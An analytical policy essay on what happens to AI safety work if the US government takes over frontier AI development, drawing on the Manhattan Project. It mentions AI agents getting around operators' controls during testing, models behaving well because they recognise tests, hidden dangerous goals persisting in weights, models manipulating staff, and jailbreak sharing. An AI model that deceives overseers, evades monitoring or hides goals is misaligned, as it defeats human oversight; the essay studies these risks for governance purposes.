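Roosevelt decided in October 1941 that the scientists would have no part in policy. He left it to a small group that included Bush, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall. Bush told the scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr got around this by meeting Roosevelt and Churchill in person. He proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was used, but Churchill rejected the plan.

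Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Germany surrendered in May 1945, but the project continued, now with Japan as the target. On 11 June a committee at the Chicago laboratory, which included Seaborg and Szilard, sent the government its objections in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). The report argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement on nuclear weapons. It recommended demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It argued that the case for waiting was even stronger if an agreement proved impossible, because using the bomb would start an arms race and the United States would benefit from a longer lead. The report said other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American head start,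 and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later.

Military censors inked over parts of the report and changed the wording where the committee had said the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone". Four senior scientists, Oppenheimer, Compton, Lawrence and Enrico Fermi, were advising the government on how to use the bomb. They considered a demonstration but could think of none that was likely to end the war, and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". So some scientists did have influence over the bomb's use, but they disagreed with their colleagues in Chicago.

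Szilard tried again with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), dated 17 July, the day after the first test. It asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms. Seventy people signed in Chicago. Howard Gest, who signed at Oak Ridge, later found 67 names from that site in the National Archives, and traced the petition's route in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. Szilard gave it to Compton on 19 July, and Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the first bomb fell on Hiroshima. Stimson and Truman were in Europe, and an assistant put it in the secret file.

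Nichols had recommended sending the petition to the president, partly because he thought this would make it easier to control scientists with political ideas and keep them to official channels. The Army did not declassify the petition until 1958. Project files contain lists that class the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and often record when they left their jobs. Gene Dannen, who published a transcription of the petition, concludes that officials used the lists to retaliate.

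A faster route probably would not have changed the outcome. Szilard later wrote that he already knew he could not dissuade the government, and wanted the scientists to go on record. The advice against the hydrogen bomb is a better test of scientists' influence, because the scientists who gave it had an official role and plenty of time. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over the bomb programme, asked its scientific advisers about a crash programme to build a weapon hundreds of times as powerful as the atomic bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, advised against it on 30 October. Six members wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to develop the weapon. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite the Soviet Union to make the same promise.

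All eight committee members opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered the work to go ahead three months later. The committee had estimated a better than even chance of success within five years, and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in three. Its report also recommended studies of how to produce more material for bombs, and more work on nuclear weapons for the battlefield. The government later expanded both, so it was still willing to take the scientists' advice on how to build a larger arsenal.

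Oppenheimer's opposition came up again in 1954, at a hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance. A lawyer for the Commission made him admit signing a statement that a super bomb "should never be produced", according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. The Commission voted four to one that June to withdraw his clearance. It based the decision on his character and associations, and said it was not punishing him for his opinions. But other advisers could see that officials had examined his past advice in a hearing about his loyalty. The energy secretary annulled the decision in 2022, long after Oppenheimer's death.

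### Secrecy and sealed compartments

Groves divided the project into compartments, so that people knew only what they needed for their own job. This rarely stopped technical results from reaching those who needed them. Gest's group at Oak Ridge, for example, prepared a dangerously radioactive form of barium, and the Army drove it to Los Alamos for physicists testing how the bomb would detonate. But nobody's job required them to know what colleagues at another site thought about bombing Japan, so the system gave them no way to share those opinions.

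*Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) points out that many workers did not know they were making a bomb, so fewer people could have signed a petition about one. Officers at Oak Ridge stopped people from circulating Szilard's petition because it implied that a bomb was nearly ready. Secrecy gave officials a respectable reason to stop a discussion they already disliked. Teller was going to collect signatures at Los Alamos, but Oppenheimer persuaded him that scientists knew too little to apply political pressure.

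Compartmentalization also weakened the safety check. Alexander Zucker, who measured nitrogen fusion at Oak Ridge with other physicists, recalled that they were not directly told why anyone wanted the numbers. This made them less likely to notice a mistake in the argument that relied on their measurements.

Szilard was among the first to ask for secrecy. In 1939 and 1940 he persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement of how well graphite works in a reactor, and another physicist, Louis Turner, to hold back an early paper on plutonium. This may have hindered Germany, whose scientists measured graphite wrongly and never discovered their mistake. But the Army later used secrecy to suppress Szilard's own petition, and it did not keep out Soviet spies. In 1944 the head of the Soviet programme reviewed about 3,000 pages of stolen documents. The secrecy rules hindered policy debate among American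 scientists more than they hindered the Soviet Union in learning how to build a bomb.

Scientists had more success when they could speak in public. After the war many of them campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission. But the same law created "restricted data", which *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) calls a sweeping new category of secret information. Oppenheimer also helped write the proposal behind the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control. Zaidi and Dafoe found that such radical schemes can win broad support, but that this support may be "tenuous and cynical" (summary reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, 2023). The plan failed, and the arms race that the Chicago committee had predicted went ahead.

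### How much of this applies to AI?

In 1941, physicists needed the government to build a bomb because they had only a few small grants and no way to build a factory. Frontier AI companies need the government much less, because they already have staff, chips and investors willing to pay for more. They can also negotiate as organisations, whereas most physicists joined the Manhattan Project individually, during a war.

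But the government could also seize a finished AI model. In 1941 there was no bomb to seize, and officials needed the physicists to invent one. Once the government had a copy of a model, it would need the developers only to build the next one, and they would lose even that bargaining power when other people, or the model itself, could do their work.

AI is harder to hide than the bomb was because it is sold to consumers. Almost nobody outside the project could have a view about the bomb before Hiroshima. Millions of people now use AI models every day, and outside researchers test them. Scientists at AI companies can warn the public before the government takes over, which the Chicago committee could not do without breaking the law. That advantage would shrink if the most important models stayed inside a classified project, because the public could still study older models but not necessarily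 the one about to be trained.

AI researchers can also build some of their views about how their work should be used into the product. A company can train a model to refuse certain orders, whereas Szilard could not design a bomb to prevent its use on a city. The government could train the refusals out, as the Anthropic case suggests, but that would take more work than setting aside a petition.

The ignition question was also easier than AI alignment because it was a single physics question that could be answered before the first test. Teller's group could exaggerate every danger and still get a reassuring result. Alignment researchers have to judge each new model, often from ambiguous tests, and have no calculation that would settle whether a much more capable system is safe. A state-led AI project would therefore have to make decisions when the safety evidence is unclear and delay has serious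 disadvantages, a situation the Manhattan Project avoided.

Ord warns against treating the bomb as a guide to what will happen with AI, and one case can't establish a rule. But some of its lessons don't depend on the details of 1945. A government that wants a powerful technology has an obvious reason to keep the people and methods that make it work, whoever originally paid for them. If anything, that reason is stronger for AI, because the methods are more complicated and companies have published less of them.

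A safety warning also needs someone who can take it to the project's leaders. Teller's worry that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere reached Compton within weeks because Oppenheimer led the group and was willing to travel to see him. A classified AI project would be compartmentalized like the Manhattan Project, and a junior researcher who found a problem might not know who was responsible for the part of the system it affected. The project could partly avoid this by clearing a few outside reviewers to see everything, which the Manhattan Project did not do for the ignition calculation.

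Influence over how their work is used is the hardest kind for scientists to keep, mainly because the government needs them less as a project advances, and this applies to AI too. Szilard had the most influence in 1939 and 1940, when officials knew little about fission and needed someone to explain its importance. By July 1945, the government had spent nearly $2 billion, the bomb worked, and he had no role in deciding how to use it. Even the official advisers of 1949 could only make recommendations. To have more than an advisory role in a state-led project, AI researchers would need to secure a veto or a binding limit in a law or contract while the government still depended on them.

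## Which parts of a company's safety work would survive a move to state control?

When the US government took over work on the atomic bomb, it kept the physicists' technical results and ignored much of their advice. An AI company's safety work also includes things the physicists did not have, such as trained models, monitoring software and written rules about when to stop. A state-led project could use these only if it received them.

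The government could build its project around one company, merge several companies, or start a new laboratory without them. Nobody has yet taken over a frontier developer in any of these ways, so predictions about which safety work would survive are judgements. But there is some indirect evidence, because companies already share safety methods with one another and with government testers, and it is sometimes possible to see whether the recipients used them.

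### Published methods

Anyone can read published research, so it would reach a state-led project even if the company that produced it was not involved. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017 as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down, and developers in the United States and China later used it to train chatbots.

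Officials can classify later work, but they cannot recall a paper that thousands of people have downloaded. But a paper on a training method usually leaves out most of the failed attempts, much of the data and many of the small settings that made the method work. Anthropic, for example, publishes Claude's constitution but not the full process for training a model on it. A new government laboratory could have the document and still spend months working out how to make a model follow it.

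### Code and unpublished methods

An alignment team's unpublished work might include training code, a collection of conversations in which a model lied, and notes on twenty methods that failed. If the government built its project around the team's company, the team could keep using all of this. A merger would remove many legal barriers to sharing it, but the code might not suit another company's models. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier company, points out that a rival can use extra chips immediately but may struggle with an improvement designed for a different model architecture. Some safety tools have the same problem. For example, a detector that reads one model's internal activity must be retrained before it works on another.

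A new government laboratory would have more trouble getting the company's safety work. Confidentiality agreements would stop people who moved there from bringing code or describing secret methods. The government could ask the company for a licence, or take the material and risk having to pay compensation. A company might give away a safety method, since a catastrophe at the state project would hurt it too, but it would probably hesitate if the code also revealed how it trains its best models.

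Simple ideas are much easier to move than code. Harris and Harris (2025) spoke to researchers for *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, who believed one expert could explain some very valuable training insights to another in ten minutes. Harris and Harris were worried about spies, but a safety researcher who changed employers could pass on a simple safety idea just as quickly, if legally allowed to share it.

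Companies have shared some unpublished safety material through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have had an agreement since March 2025 to exchange information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their models. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. The Forum credits this with helping members make their models safer, but names no safeguard that one company adopted from another. The exchange must also comply with intellectual property and antitrust law, so while it is good evidence that rivals will warn each other about attacks, it is much weaker evidence that they will share their best methods.

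### Tests and monitors

The best evidence that a state body will adopt a company's safety tool comes from Britain. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free program that tests how a model behaves when it has a chance to do something wrong. One AI model invents a situation and talks to the model being tested, and another scores the conversation for problems such as deception. Anthropic reported at the release that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, had already used an early version on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says AISI has since made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models will sabotage AI research. Anthropic has also adopted a government tool, since it built Petri on AISI's testing software, Inspect, as The Decoder noted.

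The method also works on other companies' models. In 2025 Anthropic used a similar auditing agent to run thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI's models. Anthropic later handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. A state-led project could therefore still use it without Anthropic's involvement.

Secrecy would make Petri less useful, though. A model may behave well because it recognises a test, so the latest version of Petri can reproduce the instructions and software that surround a model in real use. Outsiders could not do this for a classified system, so the project would need its own cleared staff to keep the tests realistic.

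The government helped develop another of Anthropic's tools, a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for US nuclear weapons, began testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The agency and the company then built the classifier, which in tests caught 94.8% of questions about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

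Anthropic used the classifier on Claude and promised to share its approach with the other members of the Forum. That promise is weaker evidence that the work would survive than adoption by other members would be. But because government scientists helped build the classifier, some of the knowledge behind it would probably remain in the nuclear laboratories even if every Anthropic employee refused to join a state-led project.

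Other company methods might reach a state-led project through the US government's AI testers, but those testers are in a weak position. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the center has lost staff, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

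CAISSI has still helped turn experience with frontier models into official guidance. In October it joined the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that get around their operators' controls during training or testing. The practices include watching for unexpected activity and confirming that an agent is contained before letting it resume work. The guidance draws partly on CAISSI's tests of frontier models and their safeguards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A new government laboratory could use the guidance without hiring anyone from a company.

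Foreign testers are a less reliable way for safety work to reach an American project, because Washington can influence which models they see. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US officials had reviewed them. Britain's AISI said that month that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. By October AISI was again testing some of the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express. AISI had adopted a company's testing tool but still needed access to the models.

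Outside evaluators may soon know a lot about how companies monitor their models. In November OpenAI agreed to give four evaluators access to source code, monitoring systems and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's researchers will study models at OpenAI during training runs, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. A state-led project could hire these evaluators even if it rejected OpenAI's own safety team, provided they could get clearances and OpenAI released them from any confidentiality terms.

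### What is already in the weights

A government that took a company's model would also get the values trained into it, but the dispute with Anthropic suggested that officials would soon look for refusals that interfered with their work. In jhallard's imagined continuation of that dispute, the Pentagon gets Claude without the contested contract terms, finds that the model still refuses some tasks, and demands a version that doesn't. The company replies that no such product exists and that nobody can specify it properly, because researchers don't fully understand how a model's intelligence and alignment depend on each other.

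In this scenario the company eventually has to produce the altered model anyway, though its technical objection is reasonable. Engineers who train away a refusal can test whether the model has become less honest or more willing to deceive its operators, but they cannot test every situation. How much of the earlier alignment survived would depend on how carefully they retrained the model and whether the people who understood it best were still there.

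Safeguards outside a model's weights are easier to remove than those trained into them. For example, a new owner could switch off the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June and leave the model unchanged.

After a merger, the project would probably choose one company's model as its starting point and might discard the others. It could still use the others to write training examples or criticise the new model's answers, which could pass on some of their tendencies. A new laboratory could do the same with any company model it could run, but it would have to want that model's tendencies.

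### Staff and what they know

Much of a safety team's knowledge is unwritten. For example, an experienced researcher might suspect that a good test result comes from an error in the test, and know which colleague to ask. A government that copied the company's files and weights would not get this judgement with them.

Hiring individual researchers may not be enough to get it either. Meta offered researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but by early 2026 it had not caught up with the leading American companies, as jhallard points out. This case concerns general AI research, and Meta may have had other problems, but it is some evidence that a skilled team achieves more together than the same people would if scattered through a new organisation. That would put a new government laboratory at a disadvantage.

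Resignations could damage safety teams more than other teams. If the government forced a company to remove a model's refusals, jhallard expects that senior alignment researchers would leave first, because many of them have strong convictions and enough money to give up their shares. Three or four departures in a month could cause trouble, since managers would have to reorganise the teams and new people would have to learn fragile systems.

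Harris and Harris are more optimistic about recruitment. They think many frontier researchers see their work as a calling and would accept a remote site and constant surveillance rather than be left out. Both predictions could be right, because researchers might leave after a bitter fight over refusals but join a national project they believed was necessary. Neither prediction is based on how researchers have behaved in an actual takeover.

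### Who could get a clearance?

Even researchers who wanted to stay might not be allowed to. Foreign citizens generally cannot hold a US security clearance, and a senior researcher at one leading American company told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of frontier researchers were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. This one person's estimate includes people who have since become American citizens and could apply for a clearance. Some foreign citizens can get a Limited Access Authorization, which gives them access to particular classified material. Harris and Harris want the government to use these authorizations much more widely.

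Harris and Harris also want a new vetting process, because national security officials told them that ordinary Top Secret clearances take too long and miss useful information. They propose an executive order that would let companies dismiss people over background checks without fear of lawsuits. An alignment researcher could therefore lose their job, not just their access to one project, for having relatives in China.

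The government has already shut foreign researchers out of frontier models once, without warning, when its June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered Anthropic's foreign employees. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted those employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The exemption let them return to the more sensitive model within two weeks.

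A more lasting ban is possible. Before the June executive order on AI, officials considered barring foreign employees of American companies from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that testing an unreleased model's knowledge of biological weapons or hacking could reveal export-controlled information to the person running the test. Foreign safety researchers may therefore be among the first to lose access under strict rules, because their work requires them to look for a model's most dangerous abilities.

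American policy on foreign scientists is inconsistent. In January 2026 eleven senators asked the energy secretary to ban Chinese citizens from the national laboratories, which had approved about 3,200 of them in the 2024 fiscal year, according to ANI's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*. In June the administration told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies that they could help willing companies vet their staff. In August the White House promised to attract and keep leading foreign talent in scientific fields important to national security. *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (Graham 2026) calls this promise a departure from the previous year's National Security Strategy.

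These decisions could also depend on the company. As jhallard suggests, officials could require clearances for frontier work and exempt mainly companies they liked, so that foreign researchers gradually moved to those companies. A safety team that depended heavily on foreign staff would then be more likely to survive inside a cooperative company.

Clearances would also divide the teams that remained. A cleared researcher who noticed something strange in a model might not be able to show it to an uncleared colleague who had seen the same thing before. University researchers, who have checked much of the safety work that companies have published, would mostly be unable to help.

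### Rules, boards and reputation

AI companies can change their written safety rules themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had reached version 3.3 by May 2026, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had reached version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI last updated version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, according to Samadi's *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*.

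A state-led project could copy any of a company's safety documents. If it kept the company's staff, it would probably keep many of their procedures at first, because people tend to go on using familiar checklists and test schedules. But a rule requiring training to stop is useful only if someone has the authority to stop it, and a takeover could give that authority to an official who never agreed to the rule.

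Company rules are more likely to stay in force if they become part of a law or an agreement with the government. There is a little evidence of this. OpenAI linked its November agreements with outside evaluators to the commitments on independent assessment it had made in the White House accord. If a state-led project grew out of that accord, officials would already have accepted the principle of outside assessment, but the companies' voluntary promises would not bind the government.

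Secrecy makes it hard to know which company practices have entered official rules. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A company's limits on how customers use its models are less likely to survive state control than its testing rules. Officials have proposed contract terms that would let the government freely use all the AI it buys, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*, so the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic could become standard in federal purchasing.

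Company boards would find it harder still to keep their role. A board gets its authority from company law and the people who appoint it. Under soft nationalization it might choose managers and approve budgets, but it couldn't refuse a lawful government order just because the order conflicted with the company's mission. The government might also demand seats on the board in return for rescuing a company from financial trouble, and use them to replace a chief executive who resisted. A merger would need a new board, and a new government laboratory would have no reason to recognise any company's board or safety committee.

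A good reputation with officials could help individuals more than institutions. Officials who trust a safety researcher might ask for their advice or offer them a job, whatever happens to the researcher's employer. But these relationships can end when officials leave. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became director of the US government's AI testing centre in April 2026 and was pushed out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Burns's successor resigned after a few months, so a company that had built up trust with either of them had to start again.

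One part of the government may trust a company's safety work when another doesn't. According to Anthropic, US officials were among the testers who spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. The Commerce Department still restricted the model three days after it came out.

A company's reputation may matter most before a takeover, when officials are choosing which company to build the project around. They can easily see benchmark scores, completed checklists and a willingness to accept their terms, but they would find it much harder to judge whether a safety team would notice a subtle problem. So a company could improve its chances of being chosen by cooperating, without being any better at alignment.

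### What would reach each kind of project

The table estimates how much of each asset would be available to the people running the project, not whether they would act on it. Apart from the evidence in the last column, the entries are judgements.

| Asset | The researcher's company becomes the core | Several companies merge | A new laboratory starts without them | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
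| Published methods | Nearly all | Nearly all | Most, but staff have to rediscover missing details | Good: developers already use each other's published methods |
| Unpublished methods and code | Most | Some, depending on whose systems the project uses | Little without a licence | Limited: companies share warnings about attacks |
| Tests and monitors | Most | Most tests, but fewer monitors built for one model | Public tools, and those that officials helped build | Good for public tests: AISI uses Petri |
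| Properties in the weights | Nearly all at first, less after retraining | Depends on which model the project keeps | Almost none, unless it trains on a company model's output | None from a takeover |
| Staff and tacit knowledge | Most of those who stay and get access | Some, with teams competing for places | A few people, without their old teams | Some on access for foreign staff, little on resignations |
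| Written rules | Text and habits, but uncertain force | A mixture of several companies' rules | Text only | Limited: the White House accord includes outside assessment |
| Boards and safety committees | A reduced role | Probably none | None | None for AI companies |
| Reputation with officials | Considerable, while the same officials remain | Some | Invitations to advise | Mixed: joint testing, but frequent changes of personnel |

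The first column applies to only one company. If the government chose a rival, the researcher's position would be closer to the one described in the column for a new laboratory. The rival might already have some of the researcher's methods through the Forum, but it would have its own safety team and less reason to look for help.

The government might not choose the company with the best models or the strongest safety team. It could try to improve a willing company that was behind, or put pressure on a leading company that resisted. In one of jhallard's scenarios, it picks a cooperative company and gives it chips, money and staff. Few of the safety methods developed at an uncooperative company might then reach the project, even if they were the best in the industry.

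A merger would have more mixed effects. The project could compare several alignment teams' methods on the same model, and a method that only one company had used might then protect the country's only frontier system. But the project wouldn't need four versions of the same test, and it might not have room for everyone. Situational Awareness describes a core team of only a few hundred researchers, chosen from all the leading companies.

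### Early and late takeovers

If the government took control several years before the decisive training run, it would have time to replace most of what it inherited. The models would soon be out of date. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 by September 2026, three months after the government restricted Mythos 5, although a new version number does not always mean a model trained from scratch. Officials would also have time to build secure data centres, vet foreign researchers, and train replacements for staff who left.

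Company work that doesn't depend on one model or one employer is therefore the most likely to survive an early takeover. Published methods would have time to spread, and the new staff could rediscover the details that papers left out. Congress would also have time to make company rules law, but officials would have just as much time to discard them.

A takeover in the middle of the decisive run would leave officials much less choice. Harris and Harris expect that a government that acted late would have to quickly make existing buildings and computer systems more secure, because new facilities take years to build. Officials in such a hurry would probably keep the company's code, tests and safety staff. If removing foreign researchers threatened to stop the work, officials might also give those researchers temporary exemptions, as they did for Mythos 5.

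If the state took control after the decisive training run, it would inherit the system's weights. Any honesty and willingness to accept correction that the company had trained into the system would carry over, and so would any dangerous goals the system had learned to hide. Officials could change who was allowed to use the system and try to retrain it, but they could not go back and run tests that the company had skipped before training.

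The table is also too pessimistic about rules and boards if the takeover comes late. A company's board might lose all its power on the day the government took over, but it could already have delayed the training run for six months while researchers fixed a problem, and that decision would still affect the system.

Staff would probably have less bargaining power in a later takeover, because companies are trying to automate AI research. A company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers may fall apart if the government pushes too hard, whereas one where 15 executives oversee automated research would be much easier to control. jhallard therefore thinks the government may wait until it can take over without many researchers' cooperation.

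By the time a government took control, the AI systems that safety researchers had used in their work might have some of the researchers' skills. Officials could keep using those systems after the researchers left, but would then depend on AI to judge whether other AI was safe, with fewer people able to check its judgments.

When officials take control, they may not know whether the decisive training run has already happened. They could take over what looks like the final system and decide a few months later to train a more powerful one. The first system's values would then matter less, unless it helped to train its successor. The project would also again need people who knew how the company had aligned the first system.

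## What safety work would a state-led project need, and would it use it?

A state-led project could receive a company's tests, code and staff and still ignore the company's safety work. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance to work out what such a project would need. The report assumes that the US government has taken direct control of all AGI development, and takes no position on whether this is likely or wise.

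Hastings-Woodhouse sets three priorities. The project should keep measuring how hard alignment is, for instance by testing whether methods for reducing deception still work on larger models. It should be able to abandon AGI quickly if the evidence turns bad. Its leaders should plan from the start what they would do with a decisive advantage, including how to use it without violence and without provoking an attack. These priorities are in tension with the usual reason for starting a national project, which is to build AGI before China does. Hastings-Woodhouse shares that aim but thinks racing may be a bad way to achieve it.

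### Seven safety features

Technical staff would probably notice a dangerous ability before anyone else, so the project would need rules for passing information upwards. Staff would report every quarter or so, whenever effective compute had grown by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on an agreed list. For urgent warnings, the project could copy CRITIC, the system that carries critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. Staff who thought a decision unsafe could take it to a panel outside their chain of command, an option Szilard lacked in 1945. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets its staff do this. A representative could speak for staff to keep them anonymous.

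Pause protocols would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run through one designated colleague, who would not interact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Toyota gives its assembly-line workers a similar power to stop production. Whoever asked for the halt would have to justify it within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. A saboteur could use the rule to delay training, but only for a short time before a senior person stepped in.

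The project would also have fixed checkpoints, such as before training starts, before staff use a new model in their own research, and before the model gains access to more systems. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. Similarly, nuclear regulators ask reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. In 2025, nobody knew how to write a full safety case for models much more capable than those available then, so Hastings-Woodhouse expects that a project following these rules would have to pause.

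Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a board of technical experts to judge the safety cases. A model could pass a checkpoint only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Appointments could work as they do at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, where the president appoints and the Senate confirms up to five members, no more than three of them from the same party. That board, unlike the proposed AGI board, can only make recommendations. Choosing members for the AGI board would be difficult, because many accomplished AI researchers know little about catastrophic risks.

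Internal auditors would check whether staff followed the rules and whether the rules had gaps. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Its members would not manage the risks themselves, since people who want to go ahead may persuade themselves that a risk is small. This would address part of Ord's criticism of the atmospheric ignition check, although both groups would still work inside the project.

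Two features concern other countries. An intelligence and planning office would track China's progress and prepare for crises such as a threat of war, the theft of model weights or a coup by people within the project. It would be separate from the developers, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify moving faster. A verification programme would look for ways to check that countries were obeying a treaty on AI. A forbidden computation leaves no physical trace in a data centre, unlike uranium enrichment, which nuclear inspectors can measure. One proposed solution is a chip that blocks forbidden workloads, and its designers thought they could build convincing prototypes in about 18 months.

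Finally, the project would need a plan for using AI to do AI research. If automation made development 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review the work, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants a hard limit on the speed-up. The plan would also list safety research for the AI systems to do.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests who could do some of the preparation. The other entries in this table are judgements about who has the necessary knowledge or authority.

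| Feature | What has to exist before the project begins | Who is best placed to prepare it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and dissent | Tests for the abilities on the list, and legal protection for employees and contractors who speak up | Company evaluators and outside testers; Congress for the protection |
| Pause protocols | Risk thresholds, tests for extreme abilities, and a rehearsed way to stop a run | Company staff for the procedure; outside researchers for the thresholds |
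| Board | A draft law and a list of qualified candidates | Congress, with advice from independent safety organisations |
| Audit and risk monitoring | People who understand both AI and auditing, and better ways to estimate rare risks | Outside evaluators such as METR, with help from company teams that attack their own employer's methods |
| Intelligence and crisis planning | Sound estimates of China's progress, and written plans | Officials, with research institutes |
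| Verification | Prototype chips and inspection methods | National laboratories, Nvidia and foreign researchers |
| Automated research | Detailed safety agendas, and limits on what AI may decide | Company alignment researchers, who already use AI in their work |

Officials have the authority to set up most of this but often lack the knowledge. According to AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, only a handful of people across all three branches of government understood the situation in 2025. Officials who are in a hurry and have no plan of their own might well adopt one that outsiders have already written.

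The White House's September accord contains weaker versions of some of these features. For example, the companies have promised to hire outside auditors, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

### Would a single project feel less pressure?

If only one Western project existed, its leaders could delay a training run without another American company overtaking them. Hastings-Woodhouse sees this as a key advantage, because the project could set one threshold for pausing without worrying about a less careful competitor. A government could also give the project's staff intelligence on foreign attacks and help them protect the model's weights. Anyone who persuaded the project's leaders to adopt a safety test would change practice across the American frontier, which today would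 require persuading several companies. But if the leaders refused, there would be no other frontier developer to try.

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* is more cautious about the benefits. Teams within a single project might still race each other, and regulation could slow a race between several companies. Competition can also reward safety, since companies have a reason to look for faults in their rivals' systems, to publish safety research that makes them look more responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Scrutiny such as Anthropic's 2025 audit of OpenAI's models would disappear if both companies' researchers worked for the same project.

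Some safety work would be useful to the government regardless of competition. The Trump administration's 2026 national security memo makes assurance a condition of AI contracts. Systems must be reliable, robust in unexpected conditions, steerable and controllable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Alignment researchers want most of these properties too. But the memo defines steerability as following the commander's intent, so it gives officials no reason to let a model object to an order.

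### The race with China

Centralization could affect the race with China in either direction. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* raises the possibility that pooling the country's chips would lengthen the American lead. A project that was a year ahead could then spend several months on safety at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and superintelligence.

The authors think that centralizing US development would probably intensify the race with China, though they are very unsure. China might respond by centralizing its own development, or by trying to slow the United States down, perhaps with a blockade of Taiwan. If the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, its leaders would also find a pause harder to defend, even with a comfortable lead.

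The political difficulty seems the most serious of these problems, because it would remain even if the project were well ahead. The Manhattan Project did not slow down when Germany, the rival that had justified it, surrendered. An honest estimate of China's progress would therefore be useful safety work, but only if the project's leaders were willing to give up some of their lead to be more cautious.

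### Who would be in charge?

The Pentagon's current leaders have said that they value speed. Under the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January, the heads of its main projects must demonstrate progress to senior officials every month and have a first demonstration by users within six months. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* reports that the memo also says the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress" and listed barriers in testing and evaluation among the problems to remove.

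The strategy is to get existing kinds of AI to soldiers and staff quickly. A minister who accepts an unreliable planning tool might be more careful with superintelligence, and another department could run the project instead. But if the Pentagon ran it, managers who had to show progress every month would have a strong reason to overlook an ambiguous safety result.

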